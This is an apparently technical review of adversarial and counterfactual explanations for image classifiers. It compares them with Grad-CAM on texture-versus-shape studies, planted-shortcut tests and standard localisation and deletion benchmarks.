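An image generator can add features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair by its colour alone, and most of the dark-haired people in the generator's training photographs are men. When the search darkens the hair, the generator may add a beard because dark hair and beards often occur together in those photographs. The classifier's answer changes and the picture looks natural, but a user might wrongly conclude that the beard affected the answer.

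The generator can also make the explanation less faithful while making the picture more realistic. It can remove non-robust features that the classifier uses, because they look like noise. The search then has to find some other change that alters the classifier's answer, and the user never sees those features.

Bender and colleagues draw the same distinction between editing an image and explaining a classifier. They argue that a poor-quality image that correctly shows which features the classifier used is better than a beautiful one that doesn't. Boreiko and colleagues avoided generators partly so that their images would depend only on the classifier.

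The usual scores don't show whether a generator has made either mistake. The flip rate is the share of images that get the target label, so it doesn't show which change caused the flip. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means more realism. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a method that changes nothing would get the best FID on ordinary test photographs. The semantic margin is higher for images that resemble a dog, but a good dog classifier should recognize a complete dog whichever features it uses.

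Zeng and colleagues found that more realistic edits had a weaker effect on the classifier. The table shows how the results changed as they added restrictions to FiRe on a smile task. The classifier-output score, which they call COUT, measures how strongly the edit shifts the classifier's output.

| Version of FiRe | FID | Other attributes changed | Classifier-output score | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
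| No mask | 19.13 | 2.95 | 0.88 | 95.2% |
| With mask | 3.97 | 1.44 | 0.68 | 99.9% |
| With mask and adjustable steps | 3.47 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 99.9% |
| With early stopping as well | 1.98 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 99.9% |

Part of the improvement in FID probably comes from changing less of the photograph. The lower output score doesn't prove that the pictures became less faithful, because a weaker edit can still show the right feature. Zeng and colleagues attribute the effect of early stopping to FiRe keeping the first image that changes the answer.

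The chest X-ray experiment comes closer to a test of faithfulness because it has a known object to remove, a pacemaker. FiRe changed the classifier's answer every time and had the best scores for realism and closeness to the original. But every method in the comparison changed the answer at least 97.7% of the time, and the closeness scores improve as the changes get smaller, whether or not the pacemaker caused the answer to change.

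### Tests with a planted shortcut

Bender and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a shortcut they had planted, so they knew what an explanation should reveal. One set, Square, contains artificial images of a square on a plain background. The correct label depends on the brightness of the square, but in the training data the brightness of the background was correlated with it, and the classifier learned to use the background. In a set of face photographs, a tag resembling a copyright notice appeared with smiles. In a set of tissue samples, all the malignant ones came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

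They used these sets to compare DiME, FastDiME and ACE with their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer, which, like ACE, filters the search through a diffusion model. It also trains a copy of the classifier to give the same predictions, using adversarial examples, blended images and softened labels to make the copy's gradient change more gradually. The search follows this gradient but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. At each step, the explorer restores original pixels to keep the change sparse. When it makes a second counterfactual image, it blocks the changes it used in the first.

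The explorer therefore still needs something like robust training, but applies it to a copy and leaves the classifier as it was.

To check whether a flip depended on quirks of one set of weights, the researchers trained another copy of the classifier from a different random start and tested the images on that. The table calls a flip confirmed if this copy also changed its answer. They also measured whether the explanations helped to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knew the correct labels used the counterfactual images to propose new training data. After retraining, the researchers tested the classifier on images without the planted correlation and computed

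$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}$$

A gain of 100% would mean that retraining removed every error.

| Method | Square: confirmed | Square: gain | Tag: confirmed | Tag: gain | Tissue: confirmed | Tissue: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 100.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 28.4% | 9.3% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
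| FastDiME | 36.7% | −3.3% | 14.8% | 8.3% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Smooth explorer | 96.1% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 22.0% |

ACE's 100% on Square means little because ACE changed the classifier's answer for only 3.4% of the images. DiME's result on the tagged faces is more worrying, because it changed the answer for 88.5% of the photographs but only about one in eight of those changes worked on the other copy. A change can evidently pass through a diffusion model and still be an adversarial example.

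Square also provides a direct test of whether the images show the right feature. Bender and colleagues scored how often the background changed, with 100 meaning as often as it should. DiME scored 0, FastDiME 7, ACE 37 and the smooth explorer 104. The three older methods mostly failed to reveal the feature the classifier was known to use.

Realism and faithfulness did not conflict in this test. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from their explorer, the gain on Square fell from 93.4% to 32.8%, and the share of confirmed flips fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. The diffusion model probably helped because a lighter or darker background is a realistic change. A shortcut made of faint static would be a harder test, since the diffusion model might remove the static. Without the smoothed copy, only 2% of the images changed the classifier's answer.

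The explorer's advantage may be smaller than in these results. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tested the same methods on Square with four random seeds. The explorer's average gain was 90.6%, close to the earlier figure, but DiME reached 69.1%, FastDiME 66.3% and ACE 38.8%. The protocols may have differed, so it is unclear which results are more typical.

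The 2026 paper also warns that a meaningless edit can score well if it happens to work on both copies of the classifier, and gives the most weight to gain. But a high gain doesn't show that a person would spot the shortcut. In most of the 2026 repair tests, another classifier, trained without the shortcut, evaluated each image.

### Changing one feature at a time

Planted shortcuts test whether an explanation includes the right feature, but an explanation can include that feature along with others that made no difference. Separate counterfactual images can help show which features mattered. For "blond", the smooth explorer could change the classifier's answer either by changing the hair colour or by altering features associated with men and women. If the hair does stay blond in the second image, the classifier must be responding to something other than hair colour.

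Bender, Kunz and colleagues developed a method that makes such separate edits. It represents the photograph as a vector with CLIP, the image-and-text model that TextCAM uses, and moves the vector along one direction from a prepared dictionary of features. A diffusion model then generates an image from the edited vector. The method counts a flip as verified if the prediction of the classifier under study changes and a check with CLIP shows that the intended feature changed.

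The researchers tried the method on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. Apart from features of the cars, the highest-ranked directions were rail tracks, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti. The before-and-after pictures showed that "tracks" meant a central view down a receding track, which the label alone would not have revealed. The researchers then used the altered images to retrain the classifier against this shortcut, and its average accuracy across images with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

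The generator could still add something else to the image, because the verification checks that the intended feature moved but not that everything else stayed the same. The method also can't find a shortcut that is missing from the dictionary or that CLIP doesn't represent.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, try to prevent unwanted changes during the search. They use causal relationships to steer an adversarial method away from changing spurious factors, which merely accompany the class. This should help when a generator adds a beard that the classifier ignores. But if the classifier relies on the beard, a faithful explanation has to change it, and a method that avoids doing so could hide the classifier's fault.

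## Do these explanations show the textures a network relies on?

Even when an altered image correctly shows a feature that changes a classifier's answer, the classifier may not have used that feature on the original photograph. This matters for a central claim of Woods and colleagues, that their explanations revealed "the textures and structures which were important for identifying each predicted class". If true, the claim gives adversarial explanations a clear advantage over Grad-CAM.

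Woods and colleagues support the claim with their own interpretations of altered images. Suppose an explanation for "tabby cat" sharpens a cat's stripes. Even if the sharper stripes alone raise the score, the network relied on the original stripes only if removing them from the original photograph would lower the score.

Some interpretations need less evidence than this. An adversarial search can directly test whether a network failed to recognize a tabby because its stripes were too faint, since that is a claim about what would raise the score. But when a network labels a dog as a frog, a search that makes the picture more like a frog can't establish that the shading on the dog's face caused the original label.

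### Sensitivity and use

A network is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature would change the score. It uses the feature on a given image if the feature is there and contributes to the score. The two can come apart completely. Let the score of a class depend on an amount of texture $t$ and an amount of shape $s$:

$$S = t + 3s$$

and take an image with $t = 1$ and $s = 0$. The score is 1, and all of it comes from texture. The slopes are 1 and 3, so the best L2 perturbation of size $\rho$ is

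$$\delta = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{10}}\,(1,\; 3)$$

| Feature | Amount in the image | Slope | Fall in score if removed | Change when $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.32 |
| Shape | 0 | 3 | 0 | +0.95 |

The perturbation raises the score from 1 to 4.16, and shape accounts for 90% of the rise. A viewer would see a new outline and a slightly stronger texture, and would probably conclude that the network had recognised the object by its shape, even though shape contributed nothing to the original score.

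A negative explanation, which lowers the score, can show this more accurately. If neither amount can fall below zero, there is no shape to remove, so the search correctly uses its whole budget to reduce texture from 1 to 0. But a real network may also respond to evidence against a class. If $s$ can be negative, the search reaches $t = 0.68$ and $s = -0.95$, again changing mostly shape. The negative explanation for the sandwich, which evened out the texture of the bun, is therefore better evidence that the network uses that texture than a positive explanation would be, but it isn't conclusive because the search also made the sandwich rounder.

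Heat maps have the opposite weakness. Suppose texture and shape were two channels of a network on which Grad-CAM matches HiResCAM. Multiplying each channel's activation by its slope would give the correct contributions, 1 × 1 = 1 for texture and 0 × 3 = 0 for shape, but the user would see only a bright patch and couldn't tell that it stands for texture.

To find out which features a network uses, researchers have to change one feature and measure how the network's prediction changes. They have done this for texture in two ways, and the results seem to conflict.

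### Cat-shaped images with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They made these cue-conflict images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They produced 1,280 images in 16 categories from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so each network could recognise either cue when there was no conflict.

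People saw an image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. A substantial share of answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The pattern has lasted, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) gives 20% to 40% as the typical range for networks.

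The preference comes at least partly from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted set classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. They also tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so small details alone are often enough to narrow down the class. For the repainted photographs, the figure was 10.0%.

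In cue-conflict images the texture also covers the background, so texture and shape are partly in different places. Lu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to such images. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the maps emphasised small patches or patches scattered over the background. For a network trained on images that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, to imitate a child's developing eyesight, they emphasised patches spread over the object's shape. One version of that network classified by shape 94% of the time. A heat map can therefore hint at reliance on texture when the texture extends beyond the object, but not in an ordinary photograph, where a cat's fur covers the same area as its shape.

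### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) removes cues instead of setting them against each other. The study uses four altered versions of each of 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. Two versions disrupt shape by cutting the photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. In a 3 × 3 grid the pieces are about 75 pixels wide, so shuffling them breaks up the whole object but leaves many of its parts intact. In a 6 × 6 grid they are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling breaks up the parts as well. The third version smooths away fine surface detail while keeping strong edges, and the fourth is in black and white.

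The table gives accuracy on each version as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Whole shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP's image network (ViT) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

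Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an eye or a wheel, and have no built-in preference for texture. Better training of the same network design greatly reduced its reliance on local shape. They also cite *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) as evidence that training objectives and how researchers vary the training images matter more than the design.

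How much a network relies on texture depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five sets of medical images and five sets of aerial and satellite images. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical sets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. Smoothing the texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five aerial and satellite sets, where a class such as "field" is largely a surface pattern. A faithful explanation should therefore often show a colour change for a network that classifies tissue samples and a texture change for one that classifies aerial or satellite images.

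### Why the two designs disagree

A cue-conflict test shows which cue decides the label when two cues point to different classes, while a removal test shows how much accuracy depends on one cue when the others still point to the right class. Suppose a cat's shape adds 3 to a network's "cat" score, and the texture of cat fur or elephant skin adds 1 to the score for its own class if it covers only the animal, but 4 if it covers the whole picture. The network then labels a picture of a cat's shape covered entirely in elephant skin texture an elephant, by 4 to 3. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape and fur together give "cat" a score of 4, and smoothing the fur leaves 3, which may still be enough for the correct label. The same network would look biased towards texture in the cue-conflict test and reliant on shape in the removal test.

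Burgert and colleagues criticise the cue-conflict images for putting the texture in the background as well as on the object. They add that the texture brings colour and pieces of outline with it, so a network that picks the texture class may be responding to those. They also suspect that the reported human preference for shape is too high, because people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. In their own experiment, people chose from a list of words.

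The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as one. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and would count the outline of one bottle as shape. A network that recognises patterns about 50 pixels wide, wherever they appear, would often pick the texture class in a cue-conflict image. It would also do well on the 3 × 3 shuffle and badly on the 6 × 6 shuffle, as the ResNet-50 with basic training did. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends on local patterns and makes little use of their arrangement.

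The removal test also has a weakness, because it doesn't remove the cues equally. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The 79.5% and 27.6% in the table therefore compare a mild treatment with a severe one. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and report that other ways of suppressing each cue gave similar patterns across the three kinds of image. The high accuracy after smoothing shows that an ordinary ResNet-50 can manage with much less texture, but not how it would do with none.

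A high shape score on cue-conflict images doesn't guarantee that a network uses an object's overall form either. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose contents form a larger abstract shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs classified the larger shape correctly only 14.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its internal representations still grouped the images mainly by scene.

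The dispute affects how one describes an adversarial explanation. When the search sharpens a cat's whiskers or darkens a dog's nose, the change is local, and whether it counts as texture or shape depends on the definition. A description of which pattern changed, and how large it is, is much easier for others to test than the claim that the network relies on texture.

### Robust networks rely more on shape

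The networks in these experiments were trained normally, but readable adversarial explanations come mostly from robust networks. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape. They repainted the test photographs from the Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256 image sets to destroy their textures, then measured each network's accuracy on the repainted versions of photographs it had originally classified correctly.

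| Network | Tiny ImageNet, repainted | Caltech-256, repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| Seven robust networks | 18.3–21.1% | 19.8–22.5% |

The underfitted network is a control. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was close to that of some of the robust networks, so lower accuracy alone doesn't produce the shift toward shape. Zhang and Zhu also ran the reverse test, shuffling pieces of the photographs to keep local texture but break up shape. The robust networks lost more accuracy in most cases, which again suggests that they rely more on shape.

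They also split Caltech-256 photographs into coarse and fine detail. With only the coarse detail left, an ordinary network kept 15.8% of its correct answers and a robust one kept 71.1%. With only the fine detail left, the ordinary network kept 16.5% and the robust one kept 3.6%. If a robust network hardly responds to fine patterns, an adversarial search on it is unlikely to add or remove them, so the resulting explanation may not show them even if an ordinary network depends on them.

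*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) reports the same shift on full ImageNet. The researchers tested three pairs of networks on the cue-conflict images. The two networks in each pair had the same design but were trained differently.

| Design | Shape choices, ordinary | Shape choices, robust | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary | ImageNet accuracy, robust |
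|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% | 56.5% | 39.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 57.9% |

The ordinary AlexNet chose the shape much less often here than in the original experiment, where it did so 42.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues left out 80 images without a real conflict and may have scored the answers differently, so the gap within each pair is more reliable than the exact percentages. That gap is large for all three designs. Pictures without texture gave similar results. The ordinary ResNet-50 correctly identified 4.0% of plain silhouettes and the robust one 22.3%, counting only objects that both had recognised in the original photographs.

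A texture in a robust network's explanation therefore may not matter to an ordinary network. If the explanation changes only outlines, an ordinary network may still rely on texture, because the robust training may have removed that reliance from the robust network. Woods and colleagues combined adversarial training with a penalty on the slopes, so their networks probably share the shift towards shape, though its size could differ. The kind of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu's robust networks had saliency maps that traced the contours of objects, but their network trained against spatial distortions of the image did not.

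Robust networks still use texture to some extent. The robust ResNet-50 chose the texture in about 30% of its matching answers. Chen and colleagues found that after adversarial training, more individual channels detect textures and colours and fewer detect whole objects. Some of the channels that respond to textures were very useful for classifying by shape. So a texture in an explanation may be part of how the network finds an outline, and calling it evidence of reliance on texture would be misleading even for the robust network itself.

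### Classifiers with a known cue

A more direct test is to plant a cue in a classifier's training data and see whether an explanation reveals it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tests saliency maps this way, using a tag on medical images for judging bone age. In the training data the tag appeared with the class "pre-puberty", and the classifier learned the connection. The paper compares this classifier's maps for images with the tag, its maps for the same images without the tag, and a normal classifier's maps for images with the tag. The last comparison checks for false alarms, where a map marks the tag even though the classifier ignores it. The saliency maps for the bone-age images were faint, and the paper concludes overall that such explanations may not help a user who doesn't already know what the shortcut is.

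A tag occupies its own area of the image, so a heat map should be able to show it more easily than the colour of the blue cube. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives another example of overlapping cues, in faces. Three saliency methods, including guided backpropagation, marked the same area around the nose for a "pointy nose" classifier and a "big nose" classifier. Counterfactual images distinguished the two classifiers, because one's output rose as the other's fell when the images changed.

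Counterfactual images can also reveal a planted cue by changing it instead of the expected feature. In an example from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), an image altered so that the classifier labels it "smiling" has a stronger watermark but the same unsmiling mouth. This is good evidence that the classifier is sensitive to the watermark, but it doesn't show how much the watermark contributed to the classification of any particular face. One could test that by erasing the watermark from the face.

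The diving cages that Boreiko and colleagues found show the same distinction with a cue that nobody planted. Their search added cage-like bars because these raised the "white shark" score more easily than turning part of the picture into a shark. The cage is therefore a feature with a steep slope, like shape in the worked example. But the network must have used something else to recognise a shark photographed in open water, where there is no cage.

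Bender and colleagues planted a background brightness cue, which three of their four diffusion-based methods mostly missed. This cue is more relevant to the texture claim because brightness, like texture, is a property of a surface, though it is much simpler than a pattern of stripes or fur.

To test the claim of Woods and colleagues, one could train two robust networks on the same pictures of cubes and balls, each covered in stripes or dots, with the pictures labeled by pattern for one network and by shape for the other. If the explanations show what each network relies on, people who don't know which network is which should be able to tell from the altered images. Smoothing out the pattern or changing the outline in the original pictures would confirm that each network uses the cue it was trained on. Repeating the experiment with finer and finer stripes would show how small a texture can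 be before robust training stops the network from learning it or the explanation stops showing it.

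## How do adversarial heat maps score against Grad-CAM on standard benchmarks?

Most published comparisons between adversarial perturbations and Grad-CAM test only whether an explanation marks the pixels that mattered, which is simpler than testing for texture. The standard benchmarks rank pixels or draw boxes, so they need a single number for each pixel. A perturbation has three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour, so researchers have to reduce these to one before scoring it.

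### From a perturbation to a heat map

Elliott and colleagues average the squared change over the three colours at each pixel, then blur the result:

$$m = G_\sigma * \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\delta_R^2 + \delta_G^2 + \delta_B^2\right)$$

Here $G_\sigma *$ is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The width $\sigma$, in pixels, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The result is an adversarial heat map, which has the same form as a Grad-CAM map.

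Suppose the search raises a pixel's red value by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its heat-map value before blurring is 0.06²/3 = 0.0012. Lowering red by 0.06 would give the same value, and raising all three colours by 0.035 would give almost the same. The heat map therefore shows how much a pixel changed, but not which colours changed or whether they rose or fell.

Zhang and Günther's method, FAME, uses a similar procedure. It takes the absolute change to the image, converts it to greyscale and blurs it with $\sigma = 7.7$. A blur of this width averages over roughly $4\pi\sigma^2$, or 745, pixels. Each cell of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map covers 1,024 pixels, so the finished FAME map is only slightly finer than Grad-CAM's, even though the perturbation had a separate value for every pixel.

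### Penalising changes in the middle layers

Elliott and colleagues keep the ordinary network and add a penalty to discourage the attack from scattering small changes over the whole photograph. They minimise

$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda'\sum_{l}\big\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

The margin $M(x')$ is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label, so a negative margin means the label has changed. With $T = -2$, the target is for another class to lead by 2. The middle term, the perceptual loss, penalises changes to the activations $C^{(l)}$ at a chosen set of layers, and the last term keeps the change to the pixels small. Most of the tests use $\lambda' = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$.

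Small changes to an image can grow as they pass through a network. If each of ten layers doubled a change, it would be 1,024 times as large by the end, which is how an invisible pattern can change the predicted label. The penalty is large for perturbations that grow this way, so the search has to change the label by other means.

The altered photographs still look like the originals, so viewers can't interpret them by eye the way Woods and colleagues interpreted theirs. But the changes are mostly on the object rather than the background, and they became more compact as the researchers penalised more layers and higher ones.

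In Elliott and colleagues' examples, Grad-CAM coarsely covers the whole object, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, highlights fine edges. The perceptual-loss map highlights the textured interior, such as the knit of a pair of socks. They consider this focus on texture consistent with the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues reported.

The bright interiors are weak evidence of a bias towards texture. They show where the pixels changed, but the change could have been to colour or shading as easily as to texture. The penalty may also favour some kinds of change over others, so the pattern may partly reflect the loss function. In addition, the examples were selected from images where perturbations without the penalty had missed the object.

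### Drawing a box around the object

Weak localisation tests whether a heat map can find an object when the network has learned only from labels. The researcher keeps the pixels above a threshold, takes the largest connected patch and draws a box around it. The score compares this box $A$ with a box $B$ that a person drew, using the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B}$$

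Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A photograph counts as a success if its score is at least 0.5, and the localisation error is the share of photographs that fail.

Elliott and colleagues ran this test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a 19-layer VGG network. They tried three ways of setting the threshold and searched for the best value for each method. Grad-CAM's lowest error was 0.48, compared with 0.46 for an adversarial heat map without the perceptual loss and 0.43 with it. A guided version of the adversarial heat map, which multiplies the perturbation by the gradient at the pixels, reached 0.41, compared with 0.45 for Guided Grad-CAM.

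The plain version of the adversarial heat maps beats Grad-CAM by 100 photographs. But it beats two older methods, excitation backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.44, by only 20 photographs. That difference is about the size of the sampling error in a single score.

The comparison also favoured the new method because half of the test photographs had been used to tune it, while the other methods ran with their software's default settings. The researchers chose which layers to penalise by testing on the first 1,000 photographs, then reported results on the first 2,000.

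A more basic problem is that a box shows where the object is, even if the network used something else. Elliott and colleagues list failures in which their maps marked children near a tricycle, people in front of a mountain and legs behind a lawnmower. If the network uses the legs to recognise a lawnmower, a map that marks them is faithful but loses points. Ordinary networks responded to a watermark on photographs of Granny Smith apples, and a map that correctly marked the watermark could fail this test every time.

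### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion measure the network's response instead of relying on a bounding box drawn by a person. For deletion, the researcher turns pixels grey in order of importance, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the network's response for the class along the way. The score is the average response, calculated as the area under the response curve. A low score is better because it means the response dropped early. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high score is better.

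The table gives results from Elliott and colleagues on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the difference between the two scores added.

| Heat map | Deletion | Insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Gradient at the pixels | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial, no perceptual loss, no blur | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Adversarial, perceptual loss, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
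| Adversarial, perceptual loss, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Adversarial, perceptual loss, $\sigma = 2.5$ | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, perceptual loss, $\sigma = 5$ | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Photograph compared with a blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Without blur, the adversarial heat map had the best deletion score of any method, 0.07 against Grad-CAM's 0.11, but it scored much worse than Grad-CAM on insertion. With the most blur, it had its best insertion score but was still slightly worse than Grad-CAM on both tests. No setting beat Grad-CAM on both. Grad-CAM is also slightly ahead on the difference between insertion and deletion, which *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses as one of its main measures.

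Blurring a heat map probably has opposite effects on the deletion and insertion scores because of how the selected pixels are arranged. Greying out scattered pixels can disrupt an eye, an ear and a patch of fur at once, so a speckled map does well on deletion. Insertion restores pixels to a blurred picture, and restoring a connected patch brings back a complete eye, which restoring scattered pixels doesn't do.

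Deletion also resembles the attack that produced the map. The attack finds pixels where a small change sharply lowers the score, and deletion changes those pixels and measures how far the score falls. An adversarial heat map may therefore do well by marking pixels the network is sensitive to, even if they held little of the evidence for the original label.

Elliott and colleagues made the map in the last row of the table by comparing the photograph with a blurred copy of itself, without using the network. It marks edges and fine detail, yet it beat the gradient map on both tests and the unblurred perceptual-loss map on insertion. A map that contains no information about the network can therefore score fairly well on these tests.

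### Pointing at the object

The pointing game tests whether the brightest pixel on the map for a class falls on an object of that class. The photographs come from VOC, a set whose pictures often contain several kinds of object. In a harder subset, the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and another class is also present.

| Heat map | All photographs | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the picture | 69.6% | 42.4% |
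| Adversarial, no perceptual loss | 81.2% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial, perceptual loss | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Extremal perturbation | 88.0% | 77.3% |

Always pointing at the centre is right for more than two thirds of the photographs, so useful methods can differ only within the top third of the scale. Grad-CAM's lead is small overall but reaches 5 percentage points on the harder subset, where the method has to tell one class from another. When Elliott and colleagues enlarged the photographs by half before testing, the gap on that subset shrank to 1.2 points.

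The adversarial maps needed heavy blurring here, with $\sigma = 48$. The blur treats everything outside the picture as zero, which darkens the map near its borders and moves the brightest point towards the centre, where the object usually is. This could have inflated the score, so the researchers repeated the test with $\sigma$ limited to 25. The score for the map with the perceptual loss hardly changed, at 84.8% overall and 70.5% on the harder subset. The score for the map without this loss fell to 78.8% and 58.9%, so it had depended more on the heavy blur.

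The pointing game uses only one pixel of each map, so it doesn't measure the rest. Elliott and colleagues chose a different set of layers and a different blur for each of the three benchmarks. A user who wants one explanation of one photograph would have to pick one of these settings, and the scores don't show how well that setting would do on the other two benchmarks.

### Removing pixels without leaving a hole

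Turning pixels grey creates pictures unlike any the network saw in training. The network's response may fall because of the sharp new edges, even if the missing pixels held no evidence. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to separate the effect of the edges from the loss of evidence by training a new network on the altered pictures, as Kim and colleagues did to test gradient maps. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* explains that the new network can learn to ignore the replaced pixels, so a fall in its accuracy should mean that useful information was removed.

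But retraining changes the network being explained. Suppose the original network recognises a cat by its ears and ignores its tail. A faithful map marks the ears. After researchers remove the ears from the images and retrain, the new network learns to use the tail and remains accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map marks a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the shape harder to detect. It also avoids the problem with the ears and the tail, because it tests the original network without retraining it.

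### FAME

Zhang and Günther tested FAME with ROAD and with boxes. FAME lowers the logit $z_o$ of the correct class by repeating the step

$$\bar x \leftarrow \bar x - \frac{1}{255}\cdot\frac{\nabla z_o(\bar x)}{\max|\nabla z_o(\bar x)|}$$

FAME changes the image in 500 steps. At each step, the value with the steepest slope changes by one grey level and the others change by less. The procedure comes from LOTS, an attack that Günther and others published in 2017. In effect, FAME makes a negative explanation on an ordinary network, but it uses a fixed number of steps instead of a size limit and keeps only the size of the change.

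Srinivas and Fleuret showed that other logit-based maps can change while the network's probabilities stay the same. FAME has the same weakness because it follows the gradient of a logit.

The test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five per class, that every network in the study had labelled correctly. The overlap columns give the IoU between the object box and the part of the map above a threshold. In the ROAD columns, a higher score means that removing the given share of pixels hurt the network's prediction more. FullGradCAM is Zhang and Günther's name for FullGrad.

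| Heat map | Overlap, threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | ROAD, 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.76% | 23.38% | 10.24% | 0.2665 | 1.0354 | 2.2562 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.81% | 33.05% | 13.14% | 0.2527 | 1.0200 | 2.2888 |
| FAME | 46.09% | 29.09% | 10.79% | 0.4253 | 1.1499 | 2.1672 |

FAME overlapped the boxes better than Grad-CAM at both the lowest and highest thresholds, but its lead at the highest was only half a point. High thresholds leave small marked areas, which can't score well however accurate they are. For example, if the box covers 40% of a picture and the map marks 10%, all inside the box, the overlap is only 25%.

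The overlap also depends on how a method scales its values. Squaring every value in a map doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, but a pixel at 0.5 drops to 0.25, below the lowest threshold. This changes the overlap, while the deletion, ROAD and pointing scores would stay the same. The measure is also limited because, as Zhang and Günther acknowledge, not every part of an object matters for classifying it.

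The ROAD results are more favourable to FAME. With the top 10% of pixels removed, FAME's score was about 60% higher than Grad-CAM's. Its lead was 11% at 30% removal, and at 50% it was 4% behind. FAME therefore seems better at finding the few pixels whose removal affects the classifier most, and slightly worse at ranking the larger region around them. As with deletion, though, the test resembles the method, because adversarial attacks also target the pixels that most affect the classifier. ROAD softens the edges of the removed regions but doesn't eliminate this similarity.

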